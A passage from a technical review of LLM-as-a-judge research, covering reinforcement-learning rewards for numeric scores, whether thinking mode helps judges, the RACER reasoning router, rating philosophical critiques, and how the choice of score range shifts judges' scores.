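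A reward computed after the model has finished writing also solves a problem with the digit losses, which can treat 199 as far from 200. Chen and colleagues used the negative squared error of the complete number as the reward for models that write numbers digit by digit, without reasoning. With the mean of 128 samples as the prediction, the average RMSE across 100 regression datasets was 0.533 with cross-entropy, 0.531 with the better version of number token loss and 0.515 with reinforcement learning.

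The reward penalises variance, which pushes the model to concentrate its probability on one answer. The RAFT researchers found the same drawback with sampled scores. In one example, the entropy of the predictions fell by more than half during training. When Chen and colleagues drew many samples and kept the one closest to the truth, the original model did better than the trained one. They warn that reinforcement learning tends to make predictions too narrow and poorly calibrated.

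REAL applies its squared error to the mean, so it doesn't penalise variance in this way. But the average entropy of the tokens the judge writes also fell steadily during REAL's training, and Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the score probabilities stayed calibrated.

The two methods also share a step that may be harmful. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of samples. In Chen and colleagues' test with decimal digits, the RMSE was 0.563 with this step and 0.548 without it. REAL scales its advantages in the same way. If chains A and B were the only two in a group, a reward difference of 0.15 would have the same effect as a difference of 15, so a trivial difference between two good chains could count as much as a serious error in another group. REAL's published ablations don't include a version without this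 step.

### What the reward leaves unchecked

Zhang and colleagues name two limitations. REAL depends on the quality of its training scores, so noisy or biased labels can teach the judge to give wrong scores. This is a concern with the Prometheus data, whose "correct" scores are only GPT-4's targets. The judge's reasoning may also inherit biases and errors from the underlying model.

REAL does little to correct such errors in the reasoning, because its reward depends only on the score distribution that follows. A chain full of false statements earns a high reward if it leads to the right score. In the paper's sample output, the judge praised a list of time-management tips for covering delegation and time-blocking, which the list doesn't mention. It also praised the list's emphasis on mental health, a phrase that appears only in the reference answer. The judge's mean score was 4.99, in line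 with GPT-4's very favourable feedback on the same list.

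## Judges with and without a thinking mode

The judges described so far reasoned because researchers prompted them to or trained them for judging. Many newer models have a thinking mode. Their developers train them, mainly on maths and coding problems with checkable answers, to write long reasoning before they respond. Users can switch this off in some models, so researchers can have the same model judge the same responses with and without thinking.

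The amount of reasoning in thinking mode varies widely between models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), the average per question ranged from 33 to 2,639 tokens across five models. Agreement between the models' moral verdicts was almost identical with and without thinking, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 in one mode and 0.79 in the other.

Most of the comparisons measure how often a judge picks the better of two responses. A judge can improve at this without giving scores closer to people's or becoming better calibrated.

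### Picking the better response

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, showing each pair of responses in both orders. They also tried to improve the judges without thinking, by adding a rubric, a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or seven solved examples to the prompt. The results for the largest model were:

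| Accuracy (%) | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| With seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| With a rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| With a reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

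Thinking adds about 10 points on average for all three models. For the largest model, nearly all of the gain comes from hard chat and reasoning, and ordinary chat improves by only one point. A reference answer provides more than half of the average gain, although the computation figures don't seem to include writing it. On safety, the rubric works better than thinking, probably because it states exactly what counts as a proper refusal. The rubric also works better than thinking for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on safety, but it makes the smallest model worse.

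Even with thinking, the smallest model gets less than 50% on hard chat and safety, which Jayarao and colleagues describe as worse than random. This is partly because it gave no valid verdict in 7% of hard chat cases and 4% of safety cases. If we replace those with coin flips, its accuracy is about 50% on both, which is chance level.

On a sample of M-RewardBench, a version of the benchmark in 23 languages, thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 75.57% to 84.45%, and the average improved in every language. Thinking also made the model harder to mislead. When another model had padded the worse response with extra words, the judge kept its verdict in 83.5% of cases with thinking and 73.9% without.

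These gains are compatible with Wang and colleagues' results on RewardBench. Their judges often scored responses better without a chain of thought, but reasoning helped the smaller ones name the better of two responses, the only task Jayarao and colleagues gave their small models.

### Where thinking helps and where it hurts

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It uses RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions from areas such as maths, coding and college-level science. Thinking gave the largest gains for the extra computation in maths and coding. On safety and factual knowledge, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

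Three of the paper's examples show why. In one, a maths problem apparently asked how many factors of 7 are in the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. There are seven multiples of 7 in that range, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the answer is 8. Without thinking, the judge preferred the response with the more detailed explanation, even though that response had miscounted the contribution of 49. With thinking, the judge did the calculation and chose the correct response.

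In another case, one response attributed the red colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The judge chose correctly in both modes, so the extra reasoning was unnecessary. The third question was about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. The judge chose correctly without thinking mode, but with it, the judge considered side issues, such as whether a response had explained why one fork frequency is better than another, and chose the wrong response.

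The "non-reasoning" judge in this study still wrote a short explanation before its verdict, so the experiment compares long reasoning with short reasoning and doesn't show how the judge would perform without any.

Jayarao and colleagues report that thinking takes less than twice the computation, while Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that it used about six times as many tokens with the two larger models and 19 times as many with the smallest. Both can be right, because Jayarao and colleagues include the work of reading the question and the two responses, which is the same in both modes, whereas Zhang, Zhang and colleagues appear to count only the tokens the judge writes. Users mostly notice the extra output tokens, because models write them one at a time and API providers usually charge more for output than for input.

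Thinking should help judges assess whether research is sound, because this requires a lot of checking. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges compared original machine learning research proposals with versions the researchers had tampered with. Every model became more accurate as it used more computation, though with diminishing returns, and extra computation didn't seem to make up for a weaker model. The judges were 4 to 19 points less accurate when they scored each proposal separately, because they had no second version to show them where to look.

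A thinking mode doesn't help with every checking task. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) used Gemini, Claude and GPT models to detect malicious prompts, and all of them did worse with thinking.

### Deciding when to think

If thinking helps with some pairs and not others, a program could turn it on only where it is likely to help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built a router called RACER to do this. To get training data, they ran a judge in both modes on 40,000 pairs of responses, half of them from maths and coding, and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. The router is a small neural network that takes numerical representations of the question and the two responses and outputs the probability of turning thinking on.

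Training maximises accuracy while keeping the average cost within a budget. Leaving out some refinements, the router should turn thinking on when

P(correct with thinking) − P(correct without) > λ · extra cost.

Training raises λ, the penalty per unit of computation, when the router exceeds its compute budget and lowers it when the router uses less than the budget. Suppose a verdict without thinking uses one unit of computation and thinking adds five more. If λ is 0.02, thinking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct verdict by more than 10 percentage points.

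RACER also trains its router to handle data that differs from the training set. It gives more weight to examples that the judge got wrong, and can do the same for those that take a lot of compute to judge, so that the router performs acceptably if such cases become more common.

The paper's clearest cost figures come from a pair of closely related 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason:

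| | Accuracy (%) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3 | 1.00 |
| Reason on randomly chosen pairs | 75.0 | 2.88 |
| RACER | 80.4 | 2.45 |
| Always reason | 79.9 | 4.12 |

RACER costs about 40% less than always reasoning and is slightly more accurate. A router can be more accurate than constant reasoning because it skips reasoning in some of the cases where reasoning would turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

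Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that, with the Qwen3 judges, RACER matched reasoning on every pair at about half the cost on data similar to its training set. On the three benchmarks, which differ from that data, it still did better than choosing at random which pairs to reason about. They turned off the extra weight on expensive examples for those tests, so the results don't show whether that weighting keeps costs down on unfamiliar data. RACER scored only 0.6 to 1.1 points higher than the best of three existing routers, and it sometimes cost more.

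Asking the judge whether it needs to think did not work, because the Qwen3 judges answered yes on more than 99% of pairs.

### Rating philosophical arguments

Unlike problems in maths and code, many judgments have no answer that a judge can check. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of arguments about subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1, both overall and on qualities such as correctness and clarity.

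The main error measure is based on pairs of critiques of the same argument. If the judge puts two critiques in the wrong order, the error is the difference between the expert's ratings, and if the judge ties them, it is half that difference. Reversing critiques that the expert rated 0.9 and 0.2 gives an error of 0.7, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of 0.02. The researchers average these errors over pairs and then over arguments. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, and the best model, GPT-5, had an error of 0.080.

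Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without thinking. The error was lower with thinking in six pairs, higher in three and equal in one. No difference exceeded 0.015, while the 95% intervals were about ±0.02. All the judges wrote a chain of thought because the prompt asked for one, so the comparison shows only that thinking mode added little to ordinary reasoning. The researchers' best guess is that training on maths and code doesn't carry over to philosophy.

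A judge can write a long evaluation and still get the score wrong. In one example, an argument tries to derive a moral conclusion from two factual premises: that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts rated this critique at or near 0, because the premise only reports what she believes. Claude Opus 4 went through the rubric item by item and noted that the premise is grammatically descriptive, but still gave the critique 0.9.

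### A judge trained to rate without reasoning

The 2026 post *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* uses the same dataset to ask whether a judge needs written reasoning at all. The researchers first compared ratings with and without it:

| Ranking error | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 |

Reasoning reduced the error by 23% for Opus and 8% for Qwen, but the researchers obtained the two models' ratings without reasoning in different ways. They asked Qwen for a digit from 0 to 9 and took the mean of the score distribution. Because Opus's probabilities aren't available, they turned off its extended thinking and averaged eight ratings from 0 to 99. The figures with reasoning are averages of three runs, so some of the benefit may come from averaging over several chains of thought, and a single chain might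 do less well.

They then trained Qwen to rate critiques without reasoning, using a cross-entropy loss against a bell-shaped distribution over the ten digits, centred on the expert's rating. This target closely resembles the soft target in DIST2Loss, and it avoids the split predictions that a loss on the mean allows. They trained only a small set of added weights, on a few hundred critiques.

The trained judge made smaller errors than the original Qwen on held-out critiques in all five data splits. On average, it closed about half of the gap to Opus 4.8, and it often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though both Claude models reasoned and had their ratings averaged over three runs. Longer training helped further. On one split, the error fell from 0.1106 to 0.0758 after three passes through the data, and to 0.0532 after twelve.

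Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. Among the critiques in one test set that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the original Qwen gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29% of those written by models and 10% of those written by people. The trained judge gave none of them such a high score. It kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, which suggests that it had not simply learned to distrust the style of language models. Results were less consistent when the critiques were translated into Mandarin, and the trained judge did worse than the original on two of the five splits. Longer training may help, since it lowered the Mandarin error from 0.0835 to 0.0547 on the one split where the researchers tried it, but the trained judge had already beaten the original on that split.

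The experiment shows that a judge can improve a great deal without writing any reasoning. Reasoning might still help a trained judge, but the researchers didn't train a version that reasons. They also lacked the data to do so, since experts can rate a critique much more easily than they can write an ideal chain of thought. The same person rated nearly every critique in the dataset, so the judge may have learned some of that person's particular views.

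### Reconstructing the reasoning behind human scores

In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) try to use a language model to fill in the missing reasoning. For each text that people have rated, DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b writes 16 chains of thought, each ending in a score. The researchers keep only the first chain whose score matches the human one, then fine-tune a smaller model to write that chain followed by the score.

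They tested this on eight rating tasks, including the complexity of short stories, the quality of student essays and the helpfulness of chatbot responses. The starting model was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The average results were:

| | Kendall's τ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.197 | 2.19 |
| Trained on scores only | 0.191 | 2.35 |
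| Trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains and scores | 0.281 | 1.75 |

Reasoning seems essential here, but the comparison puts the judge trained without it at a disadvantage. Its training makes a model built to reason answer immediately. The training also doesn't appear to use the distance between scores, which made a large difference for RAFT. The researchers trained this scores-only judge on all the tasks together, but trained a separate version of the reasoning judge for each task.

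A matching score is also weak evidence that the model reasoned as a person would. On a scale of 1 to 5, a model that picked scores at random would match the human score at least once in 16 attempts about 97% of the time. Real models don't pick at random, but some of their chains will still have reached the human score for bad reasons. And since every chain in the training data leads to the human score, the judge isn't trained on misleading chains, much like the TRACT judge that learned from GPT-4's feedback.

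Closeness to human scores and agreement on ranking didn't always improve together. For ratings of how engaging a story is, training cut the squared error from 1.94 to 1.36, but τ fell from 0.275 to 0.048. For the factual consistency of news summaries, τ rose from 0.141 to 0.276, but the squared error grew from 2.90 to 3.48. The average squared error of 1.75 means scores were typically off by about 1.3 points, a lot on scales with only about five levels.

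The chains can also help judges that only their developers can train. Zhang, Gao and colleagues had a language model turn the chains into clearer scoring instructions. The original instructions for story complexity described a story scored 3 as having "some complexity" but lacking depth in certain areas, while the new ones list steps to follow and typical faults at each level. Averaged over four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, τ rose from 0.316 to 0.361 and the squared error fell from 2.03 to 1.65.

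This study tests training on reasoning, not the effect of turning thinking on or off. The closest evidence on how reasoning affects closeness to human scores is still Yamauchi and colleagues' finding that it hardly changed GPT-4o's correlations once the prompt contained clear criteria. The pairwise results are a poor substitute because better ranking doesn't guarantee closer scores. On Cooper and colleagues' dataset, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower ranking error than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.118 against 0.143), but its ratings were further from the expert's, with an average weighted difference of 0.375 against 0.318.

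### Is a thinking judge better calibrated?

None of these comparisons measures calibration, which is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) measured it in judges that were only prompted and in the J1 judges, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. But the two groups differ in their training as well as in how they reason, so the results can't isolate the effect of thinking. The paper also cites earlier evidence that LLM judges tend to be overconfident.

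A judge can become more accurate and more overconfident at the same time, so higher accuracy doesn't settle the question. Overconfidence is a realistic worry because an ordinary chain of thought sharply narrowed GPT-4o's score distribution.

Thinking may also make a judge more consistent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that gpt-oss-120b contradicted itself less often at higher reasoning settings, for example when they swapped the order of two responses, though they call the improvement minor. If thinking makes a judge repeat the same mistake more reliably, estimating confidence by running the judge several times and counting the votes will show more confidence in a wrong verdict.

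The conceptual reasoning judge has the same problem as DIST2Loss, because part of the spread in its score distribution comes from the bell shape of its training target.

Models whose thinking mode can be turned on and off make a direct test fairly simple. Researchers could run the same judge in both modes on responses with known human scores, group its verdicts by confidence, and check how often it was right at each level. With thinking on, they would need several runs per response to capture the variation between chains of thought.

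## How the choice of scale changes the score

Some benchmarks have a judge score answers from 1 to 5, others from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. People often convert these scores to percentages and compare them, which assumes that the scale affects only the units. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by changing the lowest and highest scores the judge could give while keeping the judge, the criteria, the answers and the rest of the prompt the same.

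### The same answers on thirteen ranges

GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, answered 2,284 questions from six benchmarks and then graded its own answers. The benchmarks cover maths problems (MATH-500 and AIME), science questions (GPQA Main), programming tasks (LiveCodeBench), difficult user requests (Arena-Hard) and instructions with explicit constraints, such as a minimum length (IFEval). The grading prompt gave no rubric and asked for one number reflecting correctness, completeness and quality, without an explanation.

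The researchers put all the scores on a common scale from 0 to 100:

normalised score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

On a range of 0.74 to 1.48, for example, a score of 1.4 becomes 100 × 0.66 / 0.74, or about 89. A score of 4.46 on a range of 0 to 5 also becomes 89.

The table gives average normalised scores on three of the benchmarks. The last column gives the share of answers, across all six benchmarks, whose score differed by more than 10 points from their score on the 0 to 5 range.

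| Range | MATH-500 | Arena-Hard | IFEval | Moved by more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 86.5 | 97.4 | 83.2 | – |
| 0 to 1 | 85.7 | 94.9 | 80.2 | 15.6% |
| 0 to 10 | 86.8 | 93.3 | 81.4 | 9.6% |
| 0 to 50 | 87.2 | 94.8 | 82.5 | 10.0% |
| 0 to 100 | 87.8 | 93.3 | 82.5 | 10.7% |
| 0 to 1000 | 87.4 | 93.9 | 80.8 | 10.2% |
| 3 to 15 | 85.8 | 94.3 | 81.4 | 15.7% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 77.2 | 19.4% |
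| −5 to 5 | 87.2 | 97.6 | 82.0 | 11.3% |
| −5 to 2 | 88.2 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 13.8% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 85.4 | 89.9 | 77.6 | 24.0% |
| −3.7 to 8.9 | 89.1 | 94.9 | 82.3 | 14.6% |
| −2.35 to 7.85 | 88.3 | 94.5 | 83.3 | 16.1% |

Across the twelve alternative ranges, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. The paper doesn't report a control in which GPT-5-mini graded the same answers twice on the same range, so some of this movement may be ordinary variation between runs. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points was 9.6% on the 0 to 10 range and 24.0% on the 0.74 to 1.48 range, which is better evidence that the range matters.

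Narrow ranges magnify small differences in the judge's raw scores. When scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 100, a raw difference of 0.1 becomes 2 points if the original range is 0 to 5, 13.5 points if it is 0.74 to 1.48, and 25 points if it is 0.3 to 0.7.

Some ranges with a negative minimum raised the averages, possibly because the judge defaulted to 0 for some bad answers even though the range allowed lower scores. On the range from −3.7 to 8.9, a 0 becomes 29 when rescaled to 0–100.

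Kim and colleagues also added two benchmarks, WildBench and WritingBench, to compare types of task. On the four benchmarks that require judgment, an average of 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 11.8% on the four with checkable answers. The grouping is rough. Arena-Hard is in the first group, but its rate of 9.9% is lower than the rates for three of the four checkable benchmarks, probably because GPT-5-mini gave nearly all its own answers top marks. IFEval, which has the highest rate at 26.0%, is also in the first group, although a program can check many of its constraints.

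### Why 7.0 can be worth 100 or 80

A second experiment varied the ends of the range, this time using scores from 0 to 100 as the reference:

| Range | Moved by more than 10 | Most common raw score | Share of answers | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 to 15.74 | 9.6% | 15.74 | 42.0% | 100 |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 12.1% | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 |
| 6 to 7 | 16.0% | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 59.2% | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
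| 6.2 to 7.2 | 81.5% | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |

GPT-5-mini often wrote 7.0 for a good answer whether the maximum was 7 or 7.2. That is a perfect score on the 6 to 7 range, but after conversion it is 20 points short of perfect on the 6.2 to 7.2 range. The judge gave a 7.0 to only 58.5% of answers, so the other disagreements on that range must come from other scores.

The paper also reports that 57.7% of scores on the 6.2 to 7.2 range moved by more than 20 points. That figure is less certain because a 7.0 is exactly 20 points below the top, so a tiny rounding error could determine whether it is counted.

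Awkward endpoints don't always distort scores much. On a range of 1.3 to 2.04, GPT-5-mini often wrote 2.0, but this converts to 95 on a 0-to-100 scale, close enough to the top to make little difference. Widening the range also helps. With the minimum fixed at 0.74, the share of scores that moved fell from 16.0% to 9.6% when the maximum was raised from 1.48 to 15.74.

Judges favour certain numbers on ordinary scales as well as on unusual ones such as 6.2 to 7.2. When Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate summaries from 1 to 100, the models gave 90 and 95 far more often than nearby scores such as 92, and almost never went below 60. Gondara and colleagues estimate that a 0 to 100 scale is equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. That is two or three times as many as a 1 to 5 scale provides, although the 0 to 100 scale has about twenty times as many possible scores.

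In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced this bias toward certain scores to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They had four open models rate translations from 0 to 9, before and after that training. After it, the scores clustered heavily around 8 for several language pairs, even though the human scores for those pairs had quite different distributions. The trained models were still usually the better judges. The researchers tried to reduce the clustering by changing the temperature, recalibrating the score distribution or changing the range in the prompt. Changing the range worked best, but they had no rule for finding a good one.

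### Prompts in other languages

Kim and colleagues also translated the grading prompt. The table shows how often scores for the same English answers moved by more than 10 points, averaged over the twelve alternative ranges. The last column shows how often GPT-5-mini gave the maximum score on the 0.74 to 1.48 range.

| Prompt language | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | Arena-Hard | IFEval | Maximum score given |
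|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.5% | 12.0% | 10.2% | 26.3% | 33.9% |
| Korean | 10.6% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 33.9% | 21.9% |
| Chinese | 4.2% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 33.5% | 14.3% |
| Japanese | 2.1% | 15.3% | 13.8% | 34.2% | 38.7% |

English prompts gave the most stable scores except on maths. On the 0.74 to 1.48 range, the share of Arena-Hard scores that changed was 28.8% with an English prompt, 53.8% with a Korean one and 63.8% with a Chinese one. The language of the answers seems to matter less. When GPT-5-mini graded Korean answers with an English prompt, 9.3% of Arena-Hard scores changed, about the same as for English answers.

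### Seventeen judges

To see whether other judges react in the same way, the researchers had seventeen models score GPT-5-mini's answers to AIME and GPQA on two ranges, 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48. They also measured how well each judge separates right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5. Nine of the judges are shown here:

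| Judge | AUROC | Moved by more than 10 | Average movement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.934 | 12.7% | 3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.930 | 16.7% | 8.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.916 | 51.1% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.913 | 22.7% | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.907 | 5.3% | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.888 | 94.0% | 41.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.875 | 88.0% | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.841 | 15.7% | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.696 | 99.1% | 56.5 |

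Stronger judges were generally more stable, but there were many exceptions. GPT-OSS-20B separates right from wrong answers about as well as GPT-5-mini, yet its scores changed more than twice as often. Model size did not reliably predict stability either. Llama-3.1-70B was nearly as unstable as the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-8B was more stable than Qwen3-32B (15.7% against 21.0%).

### Telling the judge what the top score means

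Kim and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. One listed every allowed score, such as 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The other told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct, perfect answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one. The table shows the share of GPT-5-mini's scores that moved by more than 10 points from those on the 0 to 5 range:

| Benchmark and range | Original prompt | List of scores | Maximum explained |
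|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 6.2 to 7.2 | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, 6.2 to 7.2 | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| IFEval, 6.2 to 7.2 | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Arena-Hard, 6.2 to 7.2 | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |
| Arena-Hard, 0.74 to 1.48 | 28.8% | 24.6% | 14.1% |
| IFEval, 0.74 to 1.48 | 36.4% | 36.0% | 30.6% |

Explaining the maximum nearly solved the problem for maths, but most of it remained for the open-ended requests in Arena-Hard. With the explanation, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum of 7.2 to 95.4% of the maths answers but only 24.2% of the Arena-Hard answers. A maths answer can be fully correct, but it is less clear what would make an answer to an open-ended request perfect.

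A rubric that describes every level might help more, since it would also define the middle scores. The study didn't test one, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether judges with rubrics are as sensitive to the score range.

### Do judges agree with people most on a 0 to 5 scale?

The choice of scale should also depend on how well judges agree with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students, six women and six men, scored 150 items on each scale, with about a week or more between sessions on the same dataset. Six language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-7B, scored the same items. Both the students and the models could give fractional scores.

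The items came from six datasets, with 25 from each. Besides STS-B, MT-Bench and SummEval, these were ToxiGen, for rating how toxic a text is; MoralChoice, for rating how good a moral decision is; and TruthfulQA, for rating how truthful an answer is.

The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + remaining variance).

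Unlike Pearson's r, the ICC falls when one rater consistently gives higher scores than another. In the first section's example, Judge A scored all five responses two points higher than people did. The variance between items is 5.7, the variance between the two raters is 2 and the residual variance is 0, so the ICC is 5.7 / 7.7, or 0.74.

Li and colleagues compared the average of the twelve people with the average of the six models. They also report the average gap between the two as a fraction of the scale:

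| Scale | ICC, people and models | Average gap | ICC among people | ICC among models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

The 0 to 5 scale has the highest ICC, at 0.853, but this is only 0.013 higher than the ICC for the 0 to 100 scale. If we treat the ICC like an ordinary correlation, a rough 95% interval around 0.853 runs from 0.80 to 0.89, which includes the results for both other scales. A paired analysis could separate the scales better, because the items were the same each time, but the paper doesn't report one.

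The low result for 0 to 10 may come more from the human raters than from the models. The models agreed with each other most on that scale, but the male raters agreed less on it than on 0 to 5, with an ICC of 0.836 compared with 0.904. The women's agreement hardly changed (0.932 and 0.933).

The scale that agreed best with people's scores also varied by dataset and model. On STS-B, agreement was highest with 0 to 100, at 0.928 against 0.905 for 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, it was highest with 0 to 10, at 0.570 against 0.517. Mistral and Gemini both agreed with people best on 0 to 100, though Gemini's margin was only 0.002, and Llama had a tie for the best scale. Each dataset had only 25 items, so the differences between datasets could easily be chance.

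The published MT-Bench prompt specifies a 0 to 5 scale and describes each band, and the published MoralChoice prompt mentions a 0 to 100 scale. These may just be examples from one version of the experiment, but if the researchers used them unchanged for all three scales, some judges received contradictory instructions.

The study is therefore weak evidence for preferring 0 to 5 in general. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of when models should ignore what they remember about a user, also chose a five-point scale after a test. Three judges gave exactly the same score to 40% of items with a five-point rubric and to 10% with an eight-point one. Exact agreement is more likely with fewer options, but the judges' scores were also closer together, as a fraction of the scale, with the five-point rubric.

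### Does the scale change which answer ranks higher?

A scale that lowers every score is a smaller problem than one that changes their order. The ranking of models by average score seems fairly robust to the choice of scale. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade eight models' answers to MATH-500 and Arena-Hard on six of the ranges, and the ranking never changed, even though the 0.74 to 1.48 range lowered the Arena-Hard averages by 9.8 points.

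However, these models' average scores are far apart, ranging from 42.3 to 96.4 on the 0 to 5 range. The closest pair, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-12B, differed by 1.3 to 4.4 points depending on the range. The test provides little evidence about two versions of a model that differ by half a point.

Rankings of individual answers are less secure. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had small open models rate the coherence of summaries on four scales with five levels each. The Spearman correlations with human ratings were:

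| Judge | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 6 | 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

Adding the same number to every score can't change a rank correlation, so the judges must have ordered the summaries differently, or tied different ones, when the scale moved up or down. On the 2 to 6 scale, the Llama models gave far too many 4s and the smaller Qwen models too many 2s.

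Fujinuma's remedy is to subtract a multiple of a smaller model's log probabilities from the judge's. The smaller model is from the same family and tends to favour the same numbers, so the subtraction partly cancels the shared bias. This raised Qwen2.5-14B's average correlation over the four scales from 0.392 to 0.438, but it requires running two models.

It is unclear whether the strongest current judges also reorder individual answers when the scale changes. Kim and colleagues report only one AUROC for each judge, so their results don't show whether AUROC changes with the range. Li and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with itself across the three scales, and the average ICC was 0.958 on MoralChoice but 0.740 on MT-Bench. However, ICC reflects changes in both the level and the order of scores, and some of the disagreement is random because the models ran at temperature 1.

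The choice of scale may have too little effect to matter when judges select training data. Gondara and colleagues fine-tuned 66 models, mostly on data that judges had selected using five scoring formats, including 1 to 5, 0 to 100 and pairwise comparison. Judge-selected data beat randomly selected data, but the researchers couldn't detect a difference between the formats.

### Comparing published scores

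Comparing percentages from different scales can put models in the wrong order, even when their order is correct within each scale. In Kim and colleagues' Arena-Hard results, GPT-4o-mini beat Gemma-3-12B on every scale. But GPT-4o-mini scored 67.2 on the 0 to 10 scale and Gemma scored 69.3 on the 0 to 5 scale, so comparing only those two figures would make Gemma look better.

Changing the scale from 0–5 to 0–10 lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 4.2 points and Llama-3.1-70B's by 2.2, so subtracting a fixed correction wouldn't make scores from the two scales comparable. Because a fair comparison needs the same judge, prompt and scale for both models, a published score should come with all three.

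The paper reports two different averages for GPT-5-mini's MATH-500 answers scored from 0 to 5, 86.5 in one table and 97.8 in another, and doesn't explain the difference. This difference is much larger than any effect of changing the range on that benchmark.

### Rescaling a judge trained on 1 to 5

Converting the 1 to 5 scores of a judge such as Prometheus or TRACT to a 0 to 100 scale does not change their order. Subtracting 1, dividing by 4 and multiplying by 100 turns a mean of 3.7 into 67.5. A common mistake is to divide by 5 without subtracting 1, which gives 74 and turns the lowest possible score into 20 instead of 0.

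The converted score is still not equivalent to one from a judge that graded from 0 to 100 directly. A judge that rarely scores below 60 might give the same response an 80. Matching the two judges' scores requires responses that both have scored.

Changing the score range in the prompt is riskier with a trained judge, because its training covered only the original digits. Partly for this reason, Fujinuma left Prometheus out, so the experiments don't show how it would react to a shifted scale.

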